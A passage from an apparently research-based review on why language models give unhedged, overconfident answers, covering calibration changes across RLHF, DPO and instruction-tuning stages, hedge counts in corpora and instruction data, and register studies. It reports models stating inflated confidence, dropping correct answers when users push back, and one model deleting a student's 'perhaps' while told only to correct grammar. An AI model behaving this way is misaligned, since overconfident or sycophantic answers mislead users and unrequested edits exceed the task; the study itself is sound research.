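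The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference tuning and clustered at the top afterwards in both pairs. Both models in each pair had already been instruction-tuned, so that stage can't explain the difference.

Leng and colleagues also ran PPO on instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models and tested the results on six datasets. Accuracy generally rose, but so did the calibration error of the stated confidence. This experiment is better evidence than a comparison of released models, because the team controlled the extra stage. It doesn't show which part of the stage was responsible, though the team suspected the reward models, which tended to give higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores attached.

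Comparisons that start from a base model cover more of the training but are harder to interpret. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested the base and "Instruct" versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice exams. They measured how widely each model spread its probability over the $M$ answer options:

$$H=-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j}{\log M}$$

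The score is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. With four options, a model scores 0.68 if it puts 70% on one and 10% on each of the others, and 0.12 if it puts 97% on one and 1% on each of the others.

This score fell in all nine combinations of model and exam, and stated confidence rose in all nine. Accuracy mostly did not rise to match. On MMLU, Qwen's score fell from 0.43 to 0.13 while its accuracy went from 71.8% to 71.7%. The main exception was Mistral on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rose by 11.8 points, so part of its extra confidence was justified.

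Proskurina and colleagues attribute these changes to instruction tuning, but developers usually also apply preference tuning to models released as "Instruct". Comparing the pairs can therefore measure only the combined effect of all training after the base stage.

The calibration error of the option probabilities rose in all nine cases, while the error of the stated confidence fell in six. The base models had often stated too little confidence, so stating more could reduce the error. On ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science, the base version of Llama was right 82% of the time but stated an average confidence of 49%. The Instruct version was right equally often and stated an average of 90%, which reduced the error from 33 points to 8.5.

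The Instruct version stated about the same confidence on the harder exams. Its confidence averaged 92% on MMLU, where it was right 68% of the time, and 91% on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 76% of the time. On MMLU, this overconfidence made its calibration error worse than the base model's. The averages suggest that the tuned model had mostly learned to give a high number, though they can hide differences between questions.

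### How RLHF can hurt calibration and still leave stated confidence useful

The usual source for the claim that RLHF damages calibration is OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which found that the model's token probabilities were a worse guide to accuracy after RLHF. The better-known result of *Just Ask for Calibration* is that stated confidence is often a better guide than token probabilities in models trained with RLHF. This can look like a rebuttal of Leng and colleagues.

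GPT-4's confidence in an answer can be estimated by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agree with the most common one, or by asking it for a probability. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the first method gave a calibration error of 0.078 and the second gave 0.024. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the errors were 0.445 and 0.350.

Both findings can hold because they compare different things. Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after preference tuning, whereas *Just Ask for Calibration* compared stated confidence with sampled probabilities in the finished model. For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time. Before RLHF, its token-probability confidence averages 62% and its stated confidence averages 70%. After RLHF, the averages are 95% and 85%. RLHF has moved stated confidence 15 points further from the model's accuracy,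 but stated confidence is now the more accurate of the two because token-probability confidence has moved 33 points further.

Better calibration can still be poor calibration, as GPT-4's error of 0.350 on TruthfulQA shows. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a later study by Xiong and colleagues (2024), which found that the confidence models state tends to be too high, perhaps because models imitate how people talk about certainty.

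The advantage of stated confidence may not extend to smaller models or other kinds of questions. In Proskurina and colleagues' results, the Instruct models' stated confidence was worse calibrated than their option probabilities in eight of nine cases and equally calibrated in the ninth. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and chose from fixed options, while *Just Ask for Calibration* used much larger models and questions with free-text answers. Even in that paper, Claude 1 did worse on two of the three datasets when it stated a probability than when the researchers sampled its answers.

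In one experiment in *Just Ask for Calibration*, models expressed their confidence by picking a phrase from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", which is closer to hedging than giving a number. The researchers converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.148 with phrases and 0.201 with numbers. On TriviaQA, its error was slightly higher with phrases. GPT-4 could evidently still choose a suitable expression of doubt from a list after RLHF. This makes it more likely that its unhedged answers in ordinary conversation come from habit, since ordinary questions don't include a list of phrases or a request to express doubt.

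### Open pipelines, stage by stage

Tülu 3, a later model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a finer comparison because the institute released a checkpoint after every stage. Huang and colleagues followed the 8B version from its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. At each stage they asked the same 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers with a token-probability confidence of at least 0.95.

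| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong answers among the confident ones | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% | 3.63 |
| Instruction tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% | 1.94 |

Confident right answers became more common at every stage, so part of the change could be that the model became more confident overall. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, from about 1 in 24 for the base model to more than 1 in 8 for the finished one. The last column shows how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, and it falls throughout.

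Every stage added confident errors, and which one contributed most depends on whether the increase is measured in relative or absolute terms. Instruction tuning caused the largest relative increase, quadrupling the number of confident errors. DPO added the most errors, 363, compared with 195 for instruction tuning and 231 for reinforcement learning. The consistent direction of the change is easier to trust than its exact size, because the paper's tables give different counts of confident errors for the same base model (38 and 63) and are inconsistent about whether tuning raised or lowered Llama's accuracy.

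The same team also tested Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. At a probability threshold of 0.95, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after instruction tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop to 13 is misleading because the instruction-tuned model had begun to answer in full sentences of about 11 tokens, and uncertainty about the phrasing pulled the average probability below 0.95 even when the model gave the name a high probability. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, confident errors rose slightly after instruction tuning, from 1,341 to 1,473. First-token entropy fell at both steps, from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70.

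In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of sentence length by reading the probabilities of lettered options. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and measured the lead of each model's top answer over its second. In OLMo 2, this lead grew at every stage on all four datasets. In Tülu 3, it grew through instruction tuning and DPO, then stayed the same. Training after the base model multiplied the lead by 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy changed by only a few points, except on TruthfulQA, where it changed by up to 17. The lead also multiplied in larger versions of Llama and Qwen, up to 72 billion parameters.

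The two studies had different results for the last stage of Tülu 3. Yao and colleagues saw no change, while Huang and colleagues counted 37% more confident errors. The same training may affect multiple-choice letters and free-text names differently. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised the average confidence of another model, Qwen3-8B, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model's confidence was almost the same for every answer.

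A model may still abandon an answer in conversation when that answer has a large probability lead over the runner-up. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." On the questions where the models' leads were smallest, the released chat models abandoned more than half of their correct answers, while the base models mostly abandoned 20% or fewer. Every tuned checkpoint gave in more often than its base model at the same level of certainty, so tuning had made the models more certain, as measured by their probabilities, but also more likely to give in when challenged. Models could likewise learn a confident tone separately from their probabilities.

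### Does the name of the stage matter?

Instruction tuning made Tülu 3 more confident, but it can also make a model less confident. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data with three methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method also used in the model's original training. The copy trained with supervised fine-tuning had a calibration error of only 0.034. With DPO and GRPO, confidence stayed bunched toward the extremes.

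The starting model and the data were the same, so the training method must account for the difference. Supervised fine-tuning keeps pretraining's next-token loss, which favours calibrated probabilities. DPO and GRPO instead raise the probability of preferred or successful answers, and nothing in their basic objectives stops that probability from rising past a calibrated level, such as 70%.

However, the data in this experiment were unusual because they covered the same seven tasks as the test and included exercises in which the model judged its own answers. General collections of example answers rarely include such exercises. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can improve calibration with suitable data, though Tülu 3 shows that this doesn't happen automatically.

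### Counting words at each stage

The stage-by-stage results above all concern probabilities. *Inherited, Not Invented* comes closest to counting hedges, by tracking the word "wait" in solutions to mathematics problems. In OLMo 3, the word appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining stage. After mid-training, in which the developers added reasoning traces to the data, it appeared 4.03 times. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the finished base model then raised the rate from about 5 to almost 13.

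Reinforcement learning rarely introduced the word "wait" to models that didn't already use it. In 17 of 18 runs that started from a base model without it, the word stayed nearly absent, even though accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across all the runs. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced it in 13 of 14 models. For this word, at least, models learned the habit from training data, and later reinforcement learning sometimes amplified it.

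"Wait" signals that a model is reconsidering a step, which is different from telling a reader that an answer is doubtful. But the word appeared before the base model was finished, so comparisons that begin with the finished base model would not have shown when it appeared. They could also fail to show when plain, confident answers first appeared.

None of these studies counted unprompted hedges at every stage of an open pipeline such as OLMo or Tülu, and no such count has turned up elsewhere. It would be feasible, since *Not X, but When* (2026) tracked a stock phrase in Mandarin across 12 open checkpoints, including the base, instruction-tuned and DPO versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, using 12,518 answers to 1,061 prompts. Ten of the checkpoints used the phrase less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, while models offered through companies' online interfaces used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times.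 A verbal habit common in those models may therefore be almost absent from open checkpoints, so counting hedges in OLMo or Tülu could miss whatever makes commercial chat models sound so confident.

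## Declarative text in the training corpus

The simplest explanation for unhedged answers is that models learn from unhedged prose. Someone writing an encyclopedia entry on Mauritania looks up the capital and then writes "The capital is Nouakchott," without mentioning the lookup. A model that learns to predict such sentences can produce one about any country without checking, including countries it has learned little about. Textbooks and news reports contain similar sentences. Writers in all these genres mostly leave out what they couldn't establish, so their texts rarely include a guess that is identified as one.

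This imitation hypothesis concerns style, which a model can learn separately from claims. To learn the claim about Mauritania, a model has to raise the probability of "Nouakchott" after "The capital of Mauritania is". To learn the style, it has to favour "The capital of Mauritania is" over "I think the capital of Mauritania is", and it can learn that preference from sentences about any other country. The model can therefore use the same style for countries that the corpus barely mentions, even if it hasn't learned their capitals.

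Since a base model hedges to suit the genre of its prompt, the hypothesis also has to say which genre a question suggests. If $g$ stands for the genre that a text seems to belong to, a good predictor of text should hedge at the rate

$$P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{context})=\sum_g P(g\mid\text{context})\,P(\text{hedge}\mid g).$$

Suppose reference works hedge in 1% of sentences and forum posts in 10%. If the context is 90% likely to be a reference work and 10% likely to be a forum post, the model should hedge in 1.9% of sentences. If those probabilities are reversed, it should hedge in 9.1%. The overall share of declarative text in the corpus then matters less than the genre the model infers from a question. Fine-tuning could reduce hedging by changing the inferred genre, even if the model can still reproduce the hedging found in forum posts.

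If the hypothesis is right, base models should already write mostly plain statements. How often they hedge should depend on their training text and the genre of the prompt, and hardly at all on whether they know the answer.

### Hedges and boosters on question-and-answer sites

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) looked for markers in the Pile, a large public corpus for pretraining. They counted a few phrases in its section from Stack Exchange, a network of sites for mostly technical questions and answers. The table gives occurrences per million words.

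| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters ("I'm sure", "It must be") | 280 | 104 |
| Hedges ("It could be", "Maybe it's") | 222 | 436 |

On Stack Exchange, people asking for help used more boosters, and people answering used more hedges. In answers, hedges were about four times as common as boosters. A model that imitated those answers would therefore prefer hedges to boosters. Base models do, but most of the RLHF models in the 2024 study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues did not. Such answers can't easily explain why a chat model writes "I'm 100% certain".

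Text from such a site could still help explain why models make plain statements. At 436 per million words, the two hedges together appear about once in every 2,300 words, and most answers on the site are shorter than that. Counting other hedges as well would give a higher rate, but a model could be trained on a great many of these answers that contain neither phrase.

The markers often had little to do with confidence. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto read samples by hand and found 34 questions in which writers used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance or fit in with the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and 22 in which writers used it to narrow down a problem. In 25 answers, writers used "I think" to make an instruction or correction more polite, as in "I think this should work for you". The researchers also read 100 passages containing "100%". Writers negated it in 44 passages, half of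 which expressed the writer's own doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three passages expressed complete certainty.

A model that learns from such text may learn the contexts a phrase usually appears in instead of its literal meaning. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto found signs of this when they gave models trivia questions and the opening words of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and let the models continue. They tried 50 openings on four sets of questions. GPT-3's base model, davinci, was right 47% of the time after hedges and 40% after boosters, which express certainty. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

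Five of the six OpenAI models tested on TriviaQA were also more accurate after hedges than after boosters. GPT-4 scored 82% after hedges and 79% after boosters, and only the smallest model, Ada, did better after boosters. Much of davinci's loss in accuracy came from openings with verbs that imply a claim is true, such as "know" and "realize". Davinci named only 14% of capital cities correctly after "We realize it's", but named all of them correctly after many other openings.

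The training corpus may explain why confident words lead to worse answers. If "I'm sure" mostly comes from people who are stuck, a wrong guess is a fairly natural way for the text to continue. The rarity of some openings is a less likely explanation, because an opening's perplexity (how unexpected its wording is to the model) had almost no correlation with accuracy, at −0.03.

The experiment varied the markers in the prompt, so it shows that they can change a model's answer. The link to Stack Exchange is only a correlation, since nobody retrained davinci on a corpus with the phrases rearranged. The experiment also supplied the marker and measured the answer, whereas a chat model has the opposite problem of choosing a marker, or none, to suit an answer.

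However, davinci spread its probability slightly more evenly over the alternatives to its top answer after a hedge than after a booster. The entropy of these alternatives on TriviaQA was 2.98 after hedges and 2.92 after boosters. The differences were small but significant on all four sets of questions. So a base model can connect hedges written by someone else with a wider range of possible answers.

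### Genre and the choice of marker

Ulmer and colleagues compared markers in 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works. Both the markers and the percentages people used varied by genre. "100%" was especially common in news articles, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty. "50%" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

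They then asked six commercial models questions from the MMLU exam and checked whether the markers that were common in the corpora were also common in the answers. Their statistic, Kendall's tau, considers every pair of markers and asks whether two lists rank the pair in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.53, which means the corpora and the models matched on about two-thirds to three-quarters of the pairs. For percentages, the correlations were weaker and varied more, from 0.06 to 0.47.

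Imitation would produce these correlations, but so would an ordinary command of English, because "might" is more common than "conceivably" in almost any collection of English text. Stronger evidence of imitation would be a higher correlation with text that a model was trained on than with other text. Ulmer and colleagues couldn't make that comparison because the companies don't disclose their training data.

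Kendall's tau also does not measure how often a model hedges overall. If every marker became ten times rarer in a model's answers, their order and tau would stay the same. The result is therefore much more relevant to which marker a model picks when it uses one than to why it so often uses none.

Another of their experiments had the six models answer the same 250 trivia questions in a neutral setting and in roles such as an employee talking to a boss or a citizen at an audience with a monarch. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. In the most hierarchical settings, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms.

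The models hedged more when they addressed a monarch, though they knew just as much trivia. They seem to have followed the human habit of hedging more to superiors, which fits the idea that context influences which style a model uses. The roles also came with instructions about making a good impression, and the prompt offered hedging as an option, so the rates don't describe ordinary chats. But they suggest that models have learned several styles of hedging, including not hedging at all.

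### Base models trained on different text

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, came closer to a direct test by comparing models trained on different corpora. They trained a small model (318 million parameters) from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, including histories, Confucian and Buddhist works, medical texts and poems, and did not fine-tune it. They compared it with two older families of base models, GPT-2 and the Japanese rinna models. GPT-2 was trained on English web pages linked on Reddit, and the rinna models were trained on Wikipedia and CC-100, a collection of general web text.

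The researchers asked each model questions about familiar and unfamiliar topics, sampled many answers, and counted how many contained a marker of doubt, such as "perhaps" or "I don't know" in English.

| Models | Training text | Hedged answers, familiar topics | Hedged answers, unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (one model) | Histories, classics, religious texts | 8.3% | 3.5% |
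| GPT-2 (four sizes) | English web pages | 2.7% to 5.7% | 3.7% to 4.7% |
| rinna (three sizes) | Japanese Wikipedia and web text | 0% to 0.7% | 0% to 0.7% |

More than nine in ten answers from every model had no marker of doubt, although none of the models had been fine-tuned. Pretraining alone can therefore produce unhedged answers. The largest GPT-2 model continued the prompt "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people" and a figure for population density.

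None of the models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar topics, and the Classical Chinese model hedged less on them. Chen and colleagues attribute the Classical Chinese result to a polite formula in the old texts, where an official often says "this foolish minister does not know" before answering in detail. The model reproduces the formula when a question resembles such an exchange, but has no equivalent for a question about, say, the internet. The effect is suggestive at best, because the significance test treated seven snapshots of a single training run as independent results.

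They also tested whether the model could tell real history from invented history. Their measure was the perplexity of a passage of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Bigr),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/30 would have a perplexity of 30. Across 92 descriptions of real events the average was 31.3, and across 92 descriptions of invented events it was 74.7. Another 92 put real people in fictional situations, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the emperor with the art of flying, and averaged 132.8.

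On a much smaller set of events tracked during training, the ratio between invented and real history grew from 1.21 to 1.50, which means the model's probabilities separated fact from invention more clearly. Meanwhile, the share of hedged answers to unfamiliar questions fluctuated between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend.

However, perplexity is an imperfect measure of what the model knows. A sentence about an emperor receiving the art of flying can have high perplexity because the event is unusual, whatever the model has learned about Su Shi. The two smallest rinna models also had higher perplexity on real events than on invented ones, though not significantly, and only the largest showed the expected pattern.

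Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges. Their comparison can't support a claim that strong, because the model families also differ in language, size and list of markers. The question sets were small too, with 30 questions in English and 10 in Japanese.

Still, the Japanese result is hard to attribute to the language alone, because GPT-4o hedged heavily in Japanese when Rathi and colleagues prompted it to use markers. Chen and colleagues point instead to Wikipedia's encyclopedic style. That may be part of the reason, but CC-100 is general web text.

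The study shows that eight small base models did not learn to express ignorance from text alone. The largest had about 1.6 billion parameters, far fewer than current models, so the result does not establish the study's conclusion that expressing ignorance requires RLHF or another explicit training signal.

### Comparisons with human writers

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as news reporting or casual conversation. Register studies that include both a base model and the chat model built from it find large differences in style between the two, which suggests that chat models do not simply write like their training corpus.

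In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) started with 12,000 human-written texts, including academic papers, news, fiction and transcripts of speech. They gave a model about 500 words of each text, had it write 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. They compared the two on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe registers.

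The base versions of Llama 3 used these features at close to human rates. The tuned versions and GPT-4o differed more from human writing, with a dense style full of abstract nouns. GPT-4o used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate. One type of classifier distinguished the base models' text from human text with about 75% accuracy, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that the choice of pretraining text can't fully explain the style of tuned models, because the base models learned from the same kind of text and wrote more like people.

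This is indirect evidence about hedging. Biber's list has a category for hedges, but it covers phrases such as "something like" and "almost", which mark imprecision more than doubt. Tuned models show no common tendency in their use of downtoners, a related category that includes "barely" and "nearly". Both versions of GPT-4o used them more than people did, while all the Llama 3 models, base and tuned, used them less.

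*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) also uses Biber's features, grouped into six broad dimensions. One runs from "involved" writing, such as a personal letter, to "informational" writing. The researchers had models continue human texts and compared each model's shift in style with the ordinary difference between two halves of the same human text. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 shifted about as little overall as the human writers did. Most of the other models moved toward the informational end.

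Involved writing contains more verbs such as "believe" and "assume", so a text that becomes more informational could lose some hedges. But each dimension combines many features, so a text could also become more informational and keep all its hedges.

Milička and colleagues also identify a difficulty in attributing unhedged writing to the corpus. They treat davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, as relatively uncontaminated, because recent base models may have trained on text written by other language models. A recent base model that writes without hedges may have learned to do so partly from earlier chat models' answers in its corpus. It would still be imitating its corpus, but the habit would have originated in the fine-tuning of those earlier models.

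Both studies gave the models a sample of writing to continue, which a user's question usually lacks. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) criticise this method in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* because the sample already contains the patterns the model has to reproduce. They instead described a situation, such as an online forum where people post short stories, and left seven tuned models to find a suitable style. In all five registers, every model's writing differed from human writing much more than samples of human writing differed from each other. In casual conversation, all seven sounded less involved than real speakers. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually made little difference.

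Nieth and colleagues left out base models because such models tend not to follow instructions. The studies therefore show that base models continue a given style well, and that tuned models default to a rather informational style when no style is specified. They don't show which style a base model would use in response to a bare question, which is the most important missing evidence for the imitation hypothesis.

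Most studies that counted hedges found fewer in tuned models' writing than in human writing. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models tried to persuade quiz-takers to choose particular answers, and the people used hedging terms about 40% more often than the models. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with 116 hedging terms from human facilitators and 94 from a Llama model. The typical turn contained no hedging terms for either the humans or Llama.

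Older studies of essays had similar results. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Herbold and colleagues in which human writers used more epistemic constructions than a language model. These constructions include "must" and "should" as well as "might", so they express both commitment and doubt. Reinhart and colleagues cite similar work on ChatGPT by Jiang and Hyland. However, the models in Bakhshi's study hedged about as often as experts when the prompt asked them to be honest about uncertainty.

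None of these counts includes a base model, so we can't tell from them whether the shortage of hedges comes from the corpus or from later training. Tomani and colleagues' Llama 2 figures cover both the base and fine-tuned versions, however, and the number of hedges per answer hardly changed between them.

Tuned models can also remove hedges that are already on the page. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude Haiku model to correct only the grammar in a student's essay on self-driving cars. The student had written "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The model dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition about efficiency. A system that simply continued the style of its input would not be expected to make that change.

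This is a single example and doesn't show how often this happens. The same researchers found that three models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% when making general revisions to 86 student essays. Hedges such as "I think" and "I believe" need a pronoun, so models that make writing more impersonal could remove hedges as a side effect.

The register studies don't rule out imitation, but they make the simplest version of it unlikely. The corpus contains the informational style along with many others that base models can reproduce. Tuning may raise the odds that a model treats a question as a request for reference prose. That would change $P(g\mid\text{context})$ in the formula at the start of this section, but not the hedging rate within each genre. Nobody has tested this account directly.

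### Caveats that get lost in training

Declarative text could also produce overconfidence independently of style, because a model might learn a claim without the caveat attached to it.

Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned models on documents that presented a claim and flagged it as false. The models came to assert the claim anyway. Their measured rate of belief rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% for models trained on documents without the flags. The flags therefore prevented only about 4% of the increase seen without them.

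The training objective may explain this. Suppose one sentence in a document is "the city became the capital" and the next is "this story is false". To predict the first sentence well, a model has to raise the probability of its words, and learning to predict the second does nothing to lower that probability. The model could learn both sentences and still produce only the first when asked about the capital. If this is the mechanism, a caveat should be harder to lose when it is in the same sentence as the claim, because a model has to learn the "not" to predict "the city did not become the capital".

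A hedge can be in the same sentence as the claim, as in "The capital may have moved," or elsewhere in the document, as when an article states several claims flatly and notes at the end that historians dispute them. By the same reasoning, a model would lose the second kind more easily. This extrapolates from warnings that a claim is false, which are a much stronger signal than a "may".

The models in the experiment became confident in particular claims even though the flagged documents were full of caveats. A model that had copied the documents' style would have written more caveats, so the result is not evidence that models learn an unhedged style from unhedged text. To test for a change of style, researchers would need to ask the same models about unrelated subjects and count the hedges. The experiment also used fine-tuning on a narrow set of documents, while a pretraining corpus may mention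 a claim in many places, with and without caveats.

If the effect extends to pretraining, adding hedged text to a corpus might not make a model's writing more careful. A model trained on reports that some doctors suspect a link between a food and a disease could later state the link as fact.

### The experiment nobody has run

A direct test of the imitation hypothesis would vary the share of hedged text in a pretraining corpus and keep everything else the same. No published experiment of this kind has turned up.

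The closest experiments involve fine-tuning. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method for training models on answers whose hedges match their confidence. In one test, the researchers trained OLMo 2 13B on PopQA questions with a different vocabulary of hedges, ranging from "highly improbable" to "definite". The model's faithfulness score was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the original vocabulary, and mixing the two at random also gave 0.80. A model can evidently learn to use whichever hedges its examples contain. However, those examples came at the end of training and paired each hedge with a level of confidence, which ordinary web text doesn't do.

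To test the effect of pretraining text, researchers could train one model on a corpus and another on a copy that states the same facts with most of the hedges removed. They could count each model's hedges before and after identical fine-tuning to see whether any difference remains in the chat models. A third model could be trained on a copy that keeps the original number of hedges but moves them to random sentences. If it hedged as often and as randomly as the model trained on the original corpus, the models would have learned hedging purely as a style.

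A small-scale test would take little compute. Chen and colleagues trained their model in about ten hours on a single graphics card. A model of that size would learn few facts, but it would be enough to show whether its rate of hedging follows the rate in its corpus.

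## Example answers in instruction data

People who write example answers for instruction tuning can look up answers or skip questions they can't answer, so most of their examples are correct and plainly worded. What the model has learned differs from what the writers know. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the AI researcher Leo Gao have argued that this mismatch teaches models to answer confidently when they lack the information.

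In a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder, Schulman illustrated this with two training examples about Star Wars. In the first, the question is about the genre and the answer is "Sci-Fi". A model that learned this fact in pretraining is being trained to state something it has already learned. In the second, the question is about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the answer is "Solo". A model whose pretraining data didn't include the film may learn only to answer such questions with a title, whether or not it has learned the right one.

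Gao puts the same problem in terms of probabilities in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (behaviour cloning is training a model to imitate demonstrations). Let $h$ be something the writer knew and the model doesn't, and let $x$ be the answer. To imitate the writer, the model has to average over its own beliefs about $h$:

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then writing as if the guess were an observed fact. If a model assigns 60% probability to Nouakchott being the capital, it names Nouakchott in 60% of its answers and other cities in the rest, and it states every answer as plainly as a writer who knew the capital would.

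Suppose a writer answers 100 questions correctly in plain statements, and the model knows 60 of the answers. Because the examples contain no hedges, training makes the model hedge less on every question of this kind. If it then gets 100 similar questions and again knows 60, it will give 60 right answers and 40 guesses in the same plain wording. The result is 40 unhedged errors, or slightly fewer if some guesses are right.

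Having the writer of the example answers hedge when unsure would do little to prevent the model's confident errors. Suppose the model can answer 60 of the 100 questions, and the writer is unsure about 10 and hedges those answers. If the writer's gaps are unrelated to the model's, about 6 of the hedges will fall on questions the model knows and 4 on questions it doesn't. A model that copied this pattern would hedge needlessly 6 times and still give 36 wrong answers without a hedge. To prevent those errors, the writer would have to hedge on the 40 questions that this particular model can't answer, but the writer doesn't know which those are.

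A model's knowledge may also exceed the writer's, in which case training teaches it to hedge or request information unnecessarily. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that a model can learn two things from an example like the Han Solo one. It can memorise the fact, which does no harm, or it can learn the general habit of producing an answer, which amounts to making things up. Some readers objected that this argument holds only if fine-tuning doesn't change the facts the model has stored, and that training all of its weights could add the missing fact. That would fix the question about Han Solo, but not questions about films the model has never come across.

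Another reader cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022), in which instruction-tuned models made up information less often than base models. But that result came from tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt contains the facts. Goldberg applies the argument only to questions a model must answer from memory.

### Markers in four datasets

If writers of example answers rarely hedge, instruction datasets should contain few hedges. Ulmer and colleagues searched for markers of certainty (boosters) and uncertainty (hedges) in 10,000 examples from each of four such datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Boosters outnumbered hedges in all but Tülu 3. However, ambiguous markers such as "can" and "arguably" were the largest group in all but Aya.

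Boosters' lead over hedges depends partly on the word list, which counts "will", "must", "should" and "fact" as boosters. "You must soak the beans overnight" therefore adds a booster, although it expresses no confidence. The list also counts "likely" and "I believe" as boosters, though both leave room for doubt. Hedges may be overcounted too. "Could" counts as a hedge even in a polite request, and the search may count the month of May because it ignores capitalization.

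People wrote or edited the examples in Aya, while language models generated most of those in OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Boosters outnumbered hedges in all three datasets, so model-written answers can't be the only source of the imbalance.

These counts are weak evidence for the mismatch argument because it depends more on where hedges appear than on how many there are. Tülu 3 is a useful case because its data didn't contain more boosters than hedges. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* reports a faithfulness score of 0.52 for an instruction-tuned Tülu 3 model under an ordinary prompt, barely above the 0.5 of a model that never hedges. The hedges in the training data evidently didn't lead the finished model to hedge where it was unsure, though later preference tuning may also have affected the result.

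### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

A better test is to change only the example answers to questions the model can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They first measured how unfamiliar each question was to the base model. For trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers from the model and counted the wrong ones.

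Their hypothesis was that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question in a way that carries over to new ones, but can still reduce its training penalty by learning a single blind guess for all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}L(P,s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the example answer to question $i$ and $L$ is the penalty. In instruction tuning, the best blind guess is the overall mix of answers that the unfamiliar examples contain. The team expected models to fall back on it whenever they met an unfamiliar question.

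The first test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One model was fine-tuned on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For a second model, half of those answers were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions.

The trivia experiment is closer to the question of flat answers. Kang and colleagues trained three models on the same questions with different answers:

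- The first model saw the correct answer to every question.
- The second saw "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and the correct answer for the rest.
- The third saw "I don't know" equally often, but for randomly chosen questions.

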